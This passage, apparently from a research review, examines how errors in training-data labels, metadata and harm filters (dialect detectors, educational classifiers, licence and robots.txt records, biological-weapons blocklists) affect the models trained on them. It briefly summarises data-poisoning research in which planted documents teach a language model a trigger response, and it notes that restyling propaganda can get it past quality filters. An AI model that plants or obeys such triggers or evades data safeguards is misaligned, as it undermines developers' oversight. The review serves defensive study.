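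However, the dialect label is often wrong. When three native speakers read a sample from C4, they found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the detector had given a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, and in 23% of those it had given a probability above 0.9. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Some of the removed 37% was probably spam or explicit song lyrics, so the figure doesn't measure how much everyday writing in the dialect was lost.

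The same weakness affects the paper's test of 16 language, toxicity and quality filters. Thirteen of them were more likely to remove text labelled as African American English than text labelled as white mainstream English. But the test used texts with a probability of at least 0.8, the range where the detector had done worst in C4. Some of the texts may therefore have been mislabelled, and a filter that gives a low score to a list of search terms is working correctly. Deas and colleagues also tested transcripts of real conversations, tweets and lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters favoured the conversations, so the score depends on the kind of text as well as the dialect.

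Subject matter can affect a filter's removal rate more than geography does. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to identify who ran them, then tested ten quality and language filters on another page from each site. One filter, a set of rules from the language model Gopher, checks features such as length, repetition and symbols. It removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but 19% from sites about law. By region, its removal rates ranged only from 26% in Northern Europe to 31% in Eastern Asia.

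Many pages from the shopping and fashion sites consisted mostly of product names, and probably relied on pictures that text extraction had discarded. Removing some of these pages was reasonable, but the removals also affect whose writing a model learns from. The Gopher rules removed 42% of the pages by jewellery designers and 16% of those by counsellors. Lucy and colleagues also found that language filters can remove English pages from countries where English is not the main language, partly because the filters assume that each page is in one language.

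### Errors in educational scores

Newer quality filters are meant to measure educational value directly. To build FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had a large language model rate sample pages from 0 to 5. They then trained a much smaller transformer to predict the ratings, and kept pages that scored at least 3. An error can come from the large model's rating or from the small model's prediction of it.

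In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested whether educational classifiers respond to style. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information, then scored both versions with three of these classifiers.

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rejected originals accepted after rewriting |
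|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column uses a threshold of 3. The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu. The classifiers gave the original pages almost identical average scores, but the rewriting affected their results differently. Not every changed decision is an error, because a clearer version of a page may be easier to learn from, and the rewriting model may have added or dropped information. But someone could rewrite propaganda in the same way to get it past the filter.

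Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also had students rate 100 documents using the same instructions as the large model. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's, a big difference when the threshold is 3. But the researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

FineWeb-Edu's classifier also favours some subjects, such as science, and some kinds of writing. Deas and colleagues' detector labelled 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu as African American Language, compared with about 0.03% of a FineWeb sample. Few everyday conversations are educational in the classifier's sense, so much of this thirtyfold drop could occur without any bias against the dialect itself. The drop still matters for the finished model. *Register Always Matters* (2025) reports that small models, each trained on a single register (kind of writing)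 of web text, such as news or discussion, differed substantially in performance.

None of these studies measures how much harmful text receives a high educational score. Stranisci and Hardmeier's result for classifiers trained on Wikipedia and OpenWebText makes it likely that some does. Dangerous instructions are a particular concern because they can be clear, factual and well organised, and educational classifiers give higher scores to text with those qualities.

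### When false positives are worth accepting

Critics argue that harm filters erase the people they are supposed to protect. Stranisci and colleagues add that guardrails may suppress the same groups again when the model is in use. The case for strict filters is that some documents do so much damage that removing them justifies deleting many good ones.

That argument is much stronger for weapon-making instructions than for swearing. An insult does limited damage in a training corpus of billions of pages, and a model may need examples of abuse to recognise it. A working method for making a pathogen more dangerous could matter even if it appeared only once. The distinction between toxic and topical pages also works less well for dangerous knowledge than for hate, because the author's intent matters less. A newspaper that quotes a slur is not attacking anyone, but a neutral textbook can teach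 a dangerous method as well as a malicious one.

The false positives must also come from a filter that detects the danger in question. C4's word list deletes a fifth of the corpus's tokens, but its sexual vocabulary is little help in finding nerve agent instructions. Lowering the threshold of a classifier trained to recognise such instructions would probably catch more of them, and most of the pages it wrongly flags should be harmless chemistry and biology. Those pages are often easier to replace than writing in a dialect that is rare in the corpus, because other pages usually contain the same facts.

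Developers can also reduce the harm from false positives by not deleting everything they flag. Maini and colleagues used the higher of their two classifiers' scores for each page, which raised recall to 95% for pages with any degree of risk but overestimated the danger of many safe ones. They had a language model rewrite many of the flagged pages with explanations and warnings, so the facts in a harmless history page flagged by mistake could still be included in the training data. But rewriting replaces the author's own words, so it would not preserve a minority dialect or a first-person account.

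## Audits of source, licence, consent and date records

Software computes language labels and filter scores from a document's text, so a reader can check them by reading it. Provenance metadata, the record of a document's source, date, licence, usage permissions and processing history, is harder to check because most of it comes from outside the text. A copied article reads the same whether or not the copier had permission. An auditor has to trace the document to its source, and few have done so on a large scale. Of these fields, only licences seem to have a published overall error rate.

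### Licences

A crawler records no licence for a web page, but platforms for sharing datasets have a licence field that contributors fill in. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) checked this field for 1,858 datasets used in fine-tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. For each dataset, annotators looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself, then compared it with the entries on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, a site that indexes machine-learning research.

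About 70% of the entries on each platform had no licence. The annotators found a licence elsewhere for 60% to 69% of those datasets, depending on the platform. Missing licences hinder safety work because the audited collections include data for making models less harmful, and cautious developers avoid datasets without a clear licence.

The paper also reports that the entries were too permissive for 29% of datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. These figures include datasets whose creators had restricted use but whose entry was blank, which wouldn't mislead a developer who avoids unlicensed data. An entry that wrongly allows commercial use is more dangerous, so the table, calculated from the paper's counts, covers only datasets that each platform listed as open to commercial use.

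| Platform | Datasets listed as commercial | Annotators agreed | Really non-commercial or academic only | No licence found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GitHub | 519 | 67% | 11% | 22% |
| Hugging Face | 462 | 38% | 26% | 35% |
| Papers with Code | 351 | 89% | 2% | 9% |

The "commercial" label on Hugging Face had a precision of 38%. Its recall was 21%, because most of the datasets that allowed commercial use had a blank entry. Longpre and colleagues found that contributors often mistook the licence for a project's code for the licence for its data.

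These rates may not carry over to other datasets. Five of the 44 collections in the audit supply 92% of the datasets, so one contributor's habit could account for many of the errors. The annotators also counted OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, which they acknowledge is disputed. Those terms forbid using the output of OpenAI's models to build competing models.

The annotators recorded the licence that a dataset's creators had chosen, but the creators may have had no right to grant it. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, call this "license laundering", meaning that someone redistributes a copyrighted work under an incorrect licence. Their corpus contains eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. They left out several well-known collections, including OpenAlex and YouTube Commons, because they weren't confident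 that the copyright holders had supplied the licences. For YouTube transcripts, they instead picked more than 2,000 channels by hand.

Web pages needed a manual check too. To build the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons markers, but a page may have a marker only because it credits a photograph. They therefore inspected the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept those that had licensed all their content. A site can still put an open licence on text it copied. They warn that some such text may have entered the Common Pile, and there seems to be no estimate of how common copied text with an open licence is on the web.

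Developers may discover a licence error after training has begun, and they can't delete data from a trained model as they can from a dataset. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) describes an open French model whose developers found copyrighted material during training, in a corpus from Persée, a French academic platform. They withheld that corpus from the published dataset, but Lucie had trained on its 5.75 billion tokens twice. The corpus made up only 0.37% of the training tokens.

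### Consent

The usual record of consent is a robots.txt file, in which a website's owner lists crawlers and the parts of the site they should not visit. Owners can also set conditions in their terms of service, but most crawlers ignore these.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) compared robots.txt files with terms of service for the websites behind the corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The study covered about 4,000 of the largest domains and a random sample of 10,000 others, using archived copies from January 2016 to April 2024. By the end of that period, an estimated 5% of C4's tokens came from sites whose robots.txt completely blocked at least one major AI organisation's crawler, and an estimated 43% came from sites whose terms restricted crawling or AI use. On these estimates, at least 38% of C4's tokens came from sites that had restrictions in their terms but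 no complete block in robots.txt. The true figure could be quite different, because the 43% has a margin of error of 15 percentage points either way and software classified the terms.

The paper also reports 35.1% for sites with anti-crawling terms and no robots.txt, and 20.3% for sites with a restrictive robots.txt and no terms, without giving the denominator for either figure. These can't be shares of the whole sample of large C4 sites, because nearly all of those sites had both documents by 2024.

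Some website owners tried to refuse AI crawlers but blocked the wrong names. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of websites blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic says it doesn't own, but not ClaudeBot, the company's actual crawler. Of the sites that blocked at least one other AI organisation, 92% also blocked OpenAI but only 52% also blocked Meta. This gap is harder to interpret, because some owners may have objected to OpenAI in particular, but many had probably never heard of the other crawlers. No one seems to have asked a large sample of owners what they intended, so the overall error rate of consent records is unknown.

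The developers of two open European models treated doubtful records differently. For the Swiss model Apertus, they collected robots.txt files in January 2025 from the sites with the most text in FineWeb and FineWeb2. If a site blocked any crawler on a list of AI crawlers, they removed all its pages, including those fetched as early as 2013. If they couldn't get a site's file, they kept its text. For Lucie, Gouvert and colleagues used robots.txt files from July 2024 and looked only for blocks on Common Crawl's crawler, but they also removed sites that had no file.

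| What the site's owner did | Apertus | Lucie |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked Common Crawl's crawler | Drops the text | Drops the text |
| Blocked only OpenAI's crawler | Drops the text | Keeps the text |
| Published no robots.txt | Keeps the text | Drops the text |
| Refused in the terms, with a permissive robots.txt | Keeps the text | Keeps the text |

The Apertus rule removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. Of the FineWeb documents it removed, 64% came from sites that blocked Common Crawl's crawler. A rule that checked only for blocks on that crawler would have kept the other 36%.

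The treatment of missing robots.txt files also affects how much data is lost. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) reports requesting these files from thousands of addresses at the biggest image hosts in two training sets. About 84% returned a usable file in the smaller set and 90% in the larger one, so Lucie's rule would drop the remaining 10% to 16% without any sign of a refusal. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a later version of the Swiss model that also handles images, reports a far bigger difference for the image collection MINT-1T. Removing only the sites known to have refused would discard about 2% of it, while keeping only sites in the team's existing robots.txt database would discard about 96%, probably because that database was built for FineWeb's sites and lacked most of the others.

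Apertus's retroactive removal corrects a weakness in older corpora. Common Crawl checks robots.txt only when it fetches a page, so an owner who first objected in 2023 may still have ten years of writing in the archive. But Apertus checks for opt-outs by web address, and for some image datasets the only address belongs to a hosting service. In those cases the Apertus team records that it can't filter for opt-outs, instead of treating the host as the owner. Developers can then see that the owner's wishes are unknown, which a label of "allowed" would have hidden.

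### Dates

Most web corpora store the date a page was crawled, so the text must have existed by that date but may be many years older. A developer who wants text written before chatbots became popular can therefore rely on pages crawled before that time. A page crawled in 2024 may also contain text that old, but its record won't show this.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, measured how old text affects models. They took 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, and calculated how predictable each version was to a model. Their measure was perplexity:

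perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token))

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Perplexity is lower for text that resembles the training data. The team averaged perplexity over each month's articles, leaving out the most extreme 5% of values, and called the month with the lowest average the model's "effective cutoff".

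RedPajama was trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but its effective cutoff for Wikipedia was mid-2019. To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched its training data for Wikipedia articles and matched each one to the most similar monthly version. More than 80% matched versions from before 2023. Deduplication had not solved the problem, since RedPajama's data still contained exact duplicates and C4 contained copies that differed only in spacing.

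Deduplication can make a model's knowledge older. The Pile, another training corpus, deliberately included its newest Wikipedia copy three times. Models trained on it had a sharp effective cutoff in the right month. A model trained on a deduplicated version had an earlier cutoff, because removing the extra copies gave more weight to old versions from the web.

RedPajama's web text came from crawls between 2019 and 2023, so many of the old versions were probably current when the crawler fetched them, and the 80% is not an error rate for crawl dates. When the team tested models with older training data on *New York Times* articles sorted by publication date, the effective cutoffs matched the stated ones. Dating is less of a problem for articles that nobody rewrites than for pages with many versions. These results do not show how many pages in a crawl are much older than their recorded date.

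*LLMLagBench* (2025), a later test of training cutoffs, found that models often have several partial cutoffs corresponding to different phases of training. For these models, a single published cutoff date is incomplete.

Users risk getting outdated advice. Cheng and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a model with a stated cutoff of 2023 for tax advice and receives the rules for 2022. An old drug recommendation could do more harm. A developer who tried to remove it by deleting pages fetched before the drug's withdrawal would miss every copy of the old recommendation fetched afterwards.

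### Sources

A page's recorded address normally shows where the crawler found the text, but not who published it first. RefinedWeb, for example, excludes wikipedia.org, but Cheng and colleagues found that it still contains many Wikipedia articles crawled from other sites.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how much copied text remains after developers honour opt-outs. They removed from FineWeb-Edu every site that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which reduced its token count by 8%. Then they counted the documents that shared a run of 50 words with a page from one of three websites.

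| Website | Matching documents before removal | Matching documents after removal |
|---|---:|---:|
| *New York Times* | 0.354% | 0.267% |
| Medical Xpress | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.539% | 0.348% |

The share of documents that matched the *New York Times* fell by only a quarter, and many of the remaining matches were republished articles. Matches in the other two rows were not always copies of the site's own work, because Medical Xpress republishes material from elsewhere and most of the Stack Exchange matches were references to other websites.

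In the same study, Fan and colleagues removed another 1,158 news publishers and found, surprisingly, that their small test models did about as well as before on general knowledge and on questions about current affairs. The team suggests that the facts were still available in republished articles and other sources. A blocklist of sites with dangerous instructions would presumably have the same weakness, since copies would remain elsewhere.

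Web addresses can also change owners. If a spammer buys the expired domain of a medical charity, the charity's old articles and the spammer's new ones have the same recorded source, so a list of trusted sites would accept both and a blocklist would remove both. If opt-outs apply retroactively, the new owner's robots.txt also determines whether the old owner's writing can be used. There seems to be no estimate of how often this affects training data.

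Most web corpora also have no record of whether a person or a program wrote the text. The mass-produced translations that Thompson and colleagues found would look like ordinary pages in the records, as would the pages from a content farm in FineWeb2's Slovak text. No reliable error rate exists here either. Fine-tuning data has better records because dataset creators often explain how they made it. Longpre and colleagues could therefore determine in their licence audit that 46% of the datasets limited to non-commercial or academic use contained model-generated text, compared with about 13% of the others.

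### Tracing an output to its training data

A developer can search the training data for a model's exact words to find the documents behind a dangerous answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, which does this for OLMo, a family of models with public training data. It searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds per answer.

The system is fast because its builders sorted the data in advance. Their index, a suffix array, lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that begins there, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. For each token of the answer, the program looks up where the text from that token onward would fall in this order. The longest match is next to that place, so the program doesn't need to read the whole corpus.

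This produces many uninteresting matches, so the program multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the smallest products, which tend to be long and contain rare words. It keeps one match for every 20 tokens of the answer, or 23 for an average answer of 458 tokens. For each match it retrieves up to ten documents and ranks them by how much distinctive vocabulary they share with the user's question and the answer.

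Liu and colleagues warn that a document that matches a model's output did not necessarily cause it. A common sentence may occur on thousands of pages, and the model may have learned the fact from a page that phrased it differently. In an early test of 98 conversations, an expert rated the documents' relevance from 0 to 3. The top-ranked documents averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43, and the team later improved the settings. Researchers can search Apertus's training data in a similar way with a full-text index, but a match there does not necessarily identify the cause of an output either.

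Exact matching also fails when a model changes its source's wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test that renamed the variables in code snippets and then searched for the originals. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method, HST, on snippets of seven tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower out of 100 on a measure of how close to the top the true source ranks. Each renamed variable breaks a match, and the short stretches of code in between occur in many documents.

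A different approach is to estimate a document's influence, meaning how much less likely the output would have been without it. If *D* is the full training set and *d* is one document, then

influence(*d*) = log *p*(output | *D*) − log *p*(output | *D* without *d*)

Directly measuring how each training document affected an output would mean retraining the model once for every document. Influence functions instead estimate the effect from gradients, which describe how training on a document changes the model's parameters. A document scores highly if those changes would have made the output more likely. Liu and colleagues consider this method far too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens, and Fan and colleagues caution that such estimates can be inaccurate.

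Researchers have tested influence estimates on smaller problems. *TRAK* (2023), named after one such method, describes a benchmark in which researchers fine-tune a language model on a set of abstracts and select the facts it can state only after fine-tuning. A method succeeds if it finds the abstracts that express those facts. This is a reasonable test, but when several abstracts express the same fact, it doesn't show which of them the model learned from.

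### How one copied page misleads an investigation

Both approaches identify a text, and the developer then looks up its record to find out where it came from. An invented example shows what happens if that record is wrong. In 2018, a health site publishes a page that gives the wrong dose of a medicine, and reserves all rights. In 2023, an aggregator copies the page and puts an open licence on the copy, and a crawler fetches both pages. In 2024, the health site blocks all AI crawlers.

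Deduplication finds the original page and the aggregator's copy and keeps one at random, as in FineWeb. Half the time it keeps the copy, whose record lists the wrong publisher, a date five years too late and a licence nobody had the right to grant, and omits the opt-out. If there were nine copies, the chance of keeping a copy instead of the original would be 90%.

The chance that opted-out text stays in the data also depends on the order of the steps. If the developer applies opt-outs before deduplication, the filter removes the original and a copy always remains. If deduplication comes first, the text is removed whenever the original is the page kept. The developer could instead delete a whole group of duplicates if any page in it came from an opted-out site. The developer would then need the addresses of all the pages in the group, and would also delete text that opted-out sites copy from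 elsewhere, as Medical Xpress does.

Suppose the copy survives, the model repeats the wrong dose, and an exact search finds the document.

| Conclusion | Is it correct? |
|---|---|
| The training data contained the wrong dose | Yes |
| The text existed by 2023 | Yes |
| Someone wrote the text in 2023 | No, it dates from 2018 |
| The aggregator is the original publisher | No |
| The model never trained on the health site's writing | No |
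| An open licence covers the text | No |
| Deleting this document removes the text from the data | Only if no other copy remains |
| This document caused the answer | Possibly, but a match can't prove it |

The errors don't affect checks that use only the text. A harm filter would give both pages the same score, and the developer could still find and delete the passage by searching for its words. Finding other bad advice from the same publisher is harder, because the record points to the aggregator, so the health site's other pages stay in the corpus.

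Both pages could survive in FineWeb if they came from different snapshots, and influence estimates can then mislead as well. Suppose the model gives the wrong dose 10% of the time when trained on neither page, 60% when trained on one and 62% when trained on both. Using natural logarithms, each page's influence is log(0.62/0.60), or about 0.03, but their combined influence is log(0.62/0.10), or about 1.8. A developer who looked at one document at a time would conclude that neither page mattered much.

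### What disclosure laws require

Two laws now make developers publish some of this information. One is the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for the summary, issued in July 2025, asks for the main datasets, the crawlers used, when they collected data, and the domains that supplied the most text. Large providers list the top 10% of domains, and smaller companies can give a shorter list. Providers must also describe how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could enforce it from August 2026, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

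California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, the collection period, and whether the data includes personal information or material protected by copyright. Developers must also say whether they bought or licensed the datasets and whether they used synthetic data.

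Errors in provenance records affect some of these entries more than others. The EU's list of domains depends on the source field, so in the example the surviving page would count towards the aggregator. Crawl dates are suitable for the collection period, because both laws require developers to report when they collected the data, not when someone wrote it. California's copyright entry is so broad that almost any large web corpus would need the same answer, however many of its licence records were wrong.

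In the opt-out entry, developers are asked to describe their method, so the builders of Apertus and Lucie could both truthfully write that they follow robots.txt, even though their rules treat the same site differently. Developers can easily report synthetic data they generated themselves, but they may not know about machine-generated pages in a web crawl. Neither law requires developers to measure or publish the error rates of the records they use for their summaries.

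## Training experiments with imperfect filters

Researchers can measure how wrong labels affect the finished model by training several copies of it on differently filtered data. Counting the wrong labels isn't enough, because a model whose filter missed 2% of the dangerous documents might learn almost nothing about the subject from them, or most of it. Training several copies is expensive, so most of the experiments use small models.

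### A blocklist with 98% recall

For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters and tried to keep them from acquiring knowledge related to biological weapons. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a stage called annealing, on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and practice questions.

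The first filter matches any document that contains two or more terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. To build the list, a language model extracted candidate terms from 15,231 papers on worrying subjects, such as ways to make viruses more infectious. The team kept a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in a collection of biology papers. On a test set made up largely of research papers and rewritten versions of them, the filter had 98% recall and 58% precision. On a harder set that added web documents, recall was still 98% but precision fell to 44%.

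Those figures probably overstate the list's accuracy. The list had already flagged all the added web documents, so it could not miss any of them. The 98% therefore mostly measures how well the list recognises papers like those it came from, and its recall on other text, such as forum posts, is unknown. The language model labelled only 11% of about 75,000 flagged web documents as relevant. If those documents were typical, the list's precision on web text is closer to 11% than to 44%.

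The second-stage classifier can clear documents that the list has flagged, but the team set its threshold at about 0.01, so it clears a document only if every part looks almost certainly harmless. The list alone removed 8.42% of the documents in the first stage of training and 9.36% in annealing. Adding the classifier cut the annealing figure to 4.96%. With a threshold of 0.5, the two-stage filter removed 0.94% of the documents in the first stage and 2.02% in annealing.

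The team then tested the models on questions about related but less dangerous facts, which they call proxy knowledge. Other models could answer 405 of the 1,273 original questions from the answer options alone, so the team dropped those from the multiple-choice test. In a second, "cloze" test, the model never saw the options side by side, and the team checked which answer it assigned the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

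| Filter in main training | Filter in annealing | Multiple choice | Cloze | General ability |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List | List | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | List | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

All four filters reduced the cloze score to about chance. The multiple-choice scores stayed around ten points above chance, perhaps because the models had learned general tricks for such tests. The differences between the four filters are too small to rank them, since each multiple-choice score has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

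The false positives had little visible effect on general ability, even though the list removed about one document in twelve, most of them probably harmless. The apparent gains in the last column come mostly from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the filtered models scored between 43.2% and 44.8%, compared with 44.9% for the unfiltered one. The experiment provides much less evidence about false negatives, because the team designed every filter in the table to miss as little as possible.

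Filtering also made the knowledge hard to restore. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens from papers on the dangerous subjects, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. By comparison, circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's processing of a subject, quickly failed even when the team fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone includes it in the prompt.

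These experiments used an English web corpus. Some terms on the list, such as *Ixodes ricinus*, a species of tick, are the same in many languages, so the list might catch part of a German or Portuguese paper. The team didn't test this or route documents by language. In a multilingual pipeline, the filter's 98% would be only one of the three factors in overall recall.

### Adding errors on purpose

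Rathi and Radford tested label errors directly in their experiments on removing medical knowledge. Their best classifier labelled 89% of tokens correctly, judged against labels from a slower automatic method. They flipped a random share of its decisions, from "medical" to "not medical" or the reverse, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. If the classifier's accuracy is *a* and the share of flipped labels is *r*, then

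error rate = 1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − *r*(1 − *a*)

The second term covers correct labels that are not flipped, and the third covers wrong labels that a flip corrects. Flipping 10% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%.

The researchers measured the effect as a compute slowdown. A slowdown of 30 means that an unfiltered model needs only a thirtieth of the compute to predict medical text as well as the filtered model does. Without added errors, the slowdown for their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about 30 when they filtered whole documents and more than 7,000 when they removed individual tokens. Adding errors reduced the slowdown sharply at first and then more gradually. Improving a good classifier may therefore help more than improving a poor one by a similar amount.

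Real errors are less evenly spread than random flips. Random flips leave scattered medical words in the data, whereas a classifier may miss a whole page about a drug if it doesn't recognise the brand name, and a wrong language label can make the filter miss an entire document. A model probably learns more from a complete passage than from the same number of isolated words, so real errors could do more damage than this experiment suggests. The flips also produced both false positives and false negatives, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

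A developer who can't improve a classifier can lower its threshold to remove more text. Rathi and Radford found that, in large enough models, removing more tokens gave a better trade-off between predicting medical text poorly and predicting other text well. Even a crude filter removes a larger share of the medical text than of everything else, and a large model can learn other subjects from what remains. Aggressive filtering still made the models somewhat worse at everything. This decline would presumably be much larger in a low-resource language, where little text would remain.

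Poor labels can also make the filter itself worse when developers train it on them. Rathi and Radford had a weak classifier label some text, then trained a stronger one on those labels. The stronger classifier outperformed the weak one when the labels were for individual tokens, but did worse when they were for whole documents. This matters for languages without a good harm classifier to start from, although the experiment used only English.

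### Containing what the filter misses

A different approach accepts that the filter will miss some documents and limits what the model learns from them. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small part of the model for unwanted knowledge and delete that part after training. Each document's label determines how it affects the model during training.

| Label | Reserved part | Rest of the model |
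|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | Updated | Not updated |
| Confidently harmless | Switched off | Updated |
| No label | Updated | Updated |

Unwanted documents that the filter missed are in the last row, so the rest of the model could learn from them. In practice, the model seems to store most of what it learns from them in the reserved part. The labelled documents have already trained that part to predict this kind of text, so it also contributes much of the prediction on similar unlabelled text and receives much of the resulting update. The researchers call this absorption.

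The team checked this by measuring how strongly different texts would change each part of a trained model. Unwanted text changed the reserved part much more than harmless text did, but it changed the rest of the model nearly as much as harmless text did. The size of the changes therefore can't fully explain why so little unwanted knowledge ends up in the rest of the model, and the team suspects that their direction matters too.

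In its main test, the team trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of simple children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They left some of the Spanish text unlabelled, much as if a language identifier had failed to recognise it. Ordinary filtering quickly became less effective, because even a small amount of missed Spanish made the model noticeably better at the language.

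The new method tolerated far more unlabelled text. When the team left 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, or 144 million tokens, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model whose training data included 965,000 tokens of it. By this measure, 0.7% of the missed text had leaked into the rest of the model. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% for miss rates up to 40%. It was lower in larger models, although even the largest model tested was very small.

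The method made the model slightly worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish missed, the model's final English score was about what the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training. Across many combinations of false positives and false negatives, the method removed Spanish more thoroughly than filtering whenever the filter missed some of it. The advantage was clearest when the filter caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish.

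The identifier's errors were unusually easy to absorb in this experiment. The team chose the unlabelled stories at random, so they closely resembled the labelled ones. A real identifier is especially likely to miss short, informal or mixed-language text, and the reserved part may not recognise that text either. Spanish also made up more than half of the training data, a far larger share than stray foreign text makes up in an English corpus. The team measured only how well the model predicted Spanish stories, which doesn't show whether a model would refuse a dangerous request in Spanish.

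A second test used more realistic labels, from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. The team tried to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters, then counted how many steps of fine-tuning restored it. This took 350 steps with the new method and 325 with a filter that removed only biology articles, so the method added little protection by this measure. A stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science matched the new method's 350 steps, but the new method kept more of the model's knowledge of those subjects.

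### Whether the number or the share matters

A filter that misses 2% of dangerous documents would leave 200 in a corpus that contains 10,000 of them. In a corpus ten times as large with the same mix of text, it would leave 2,000, which is the same share of the data. If a model's knowledge depends on how many dangerous documents it has seen, developers need better filters as their corpora grow. If it depends on the share, a filter that works for a small model should work for a large one.

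The main evidence that the number of mislabelled documents matters comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change a model's behaviour. Shilov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Souly, Rando and colleagues, which found that an attack needs a nearly constant number of planted documents even as models and their training data grow. Shilov and colleagues extend this finding to mislabelled documents and conclude that larger models need more accurate filters.

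That conclusion may not hold for ordinary missed text. An attacker can make every planted document teach the same response to the same unusual phrase, and nothing else in the corpus contradicts it. Documents missed by a filter are much more varied. A hundred of them might each cover a different subject, or all repeat the same introduction to virology without giving a usable method. But missed documents may also build on harmless biology the model learned elsewhere, so a few informative ones could be enough.

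An experiment on images suggests the opposite. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on collections with different numbers and shares of unsafe images, such as violent or sexual ones. They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, nine-tenths of which were attempts to get an unsafe image.

| Training images | Unsafe images | Unsafe share | Unsafe outputs |
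|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7.9 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 8.6 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |

Models trained on collections with the same share of unsafe images produced similar results, even when the number of unsafe images differed eightfold. When two collections each contained 96,000 unsafe images, the model trained on the smaller collection produced many more unsafe pictures.

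However, all the models trained for the same number of steps, so those with smaller collections went through each image more often. The model with 96,000 unsafe images among 7.9 million went through each image about three times, while the model with the same 96,000 among one million did so about 26 times. To separate the effect of share from that of repetition, the team trained another model, with an unsafe share of 0.6%, for twice as long. Its rate of unsafe outputs rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%, whereas doubling the share added 1.6 points. This supports the team's view that the share matters most, at least for a fixed amount of training.

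The result may not apply to dangerous knowledge in text. Nudity and violence are broad visual categories, and an image model can combine safe elements into an unsafe picture. This may be why the model trained on no unsafe images still produced so many. Even when the team kept only images that all four safety classifiers labeled safe, the rate of unsafe outputs was 13.6%. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, filtering reduced the cloze score to chance, as one would expect if a model can't infer a specific laboratory fact from general knowledge.

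Harmless fine-tuning also affected the two kinds of model differently. It did not improve the filtered language models' knowledge of the dangerous biology, but it raised the cleanest image model's unsafe rate by 8.7 points. Toxicity in text seems to be more like the image case. The *Deep Ignorance* team tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. The team suspects that filtering works best on precise knowledge found in relatively few documents. If so, that is another reason to filter more strictly for weapon-making instructions than for insults.

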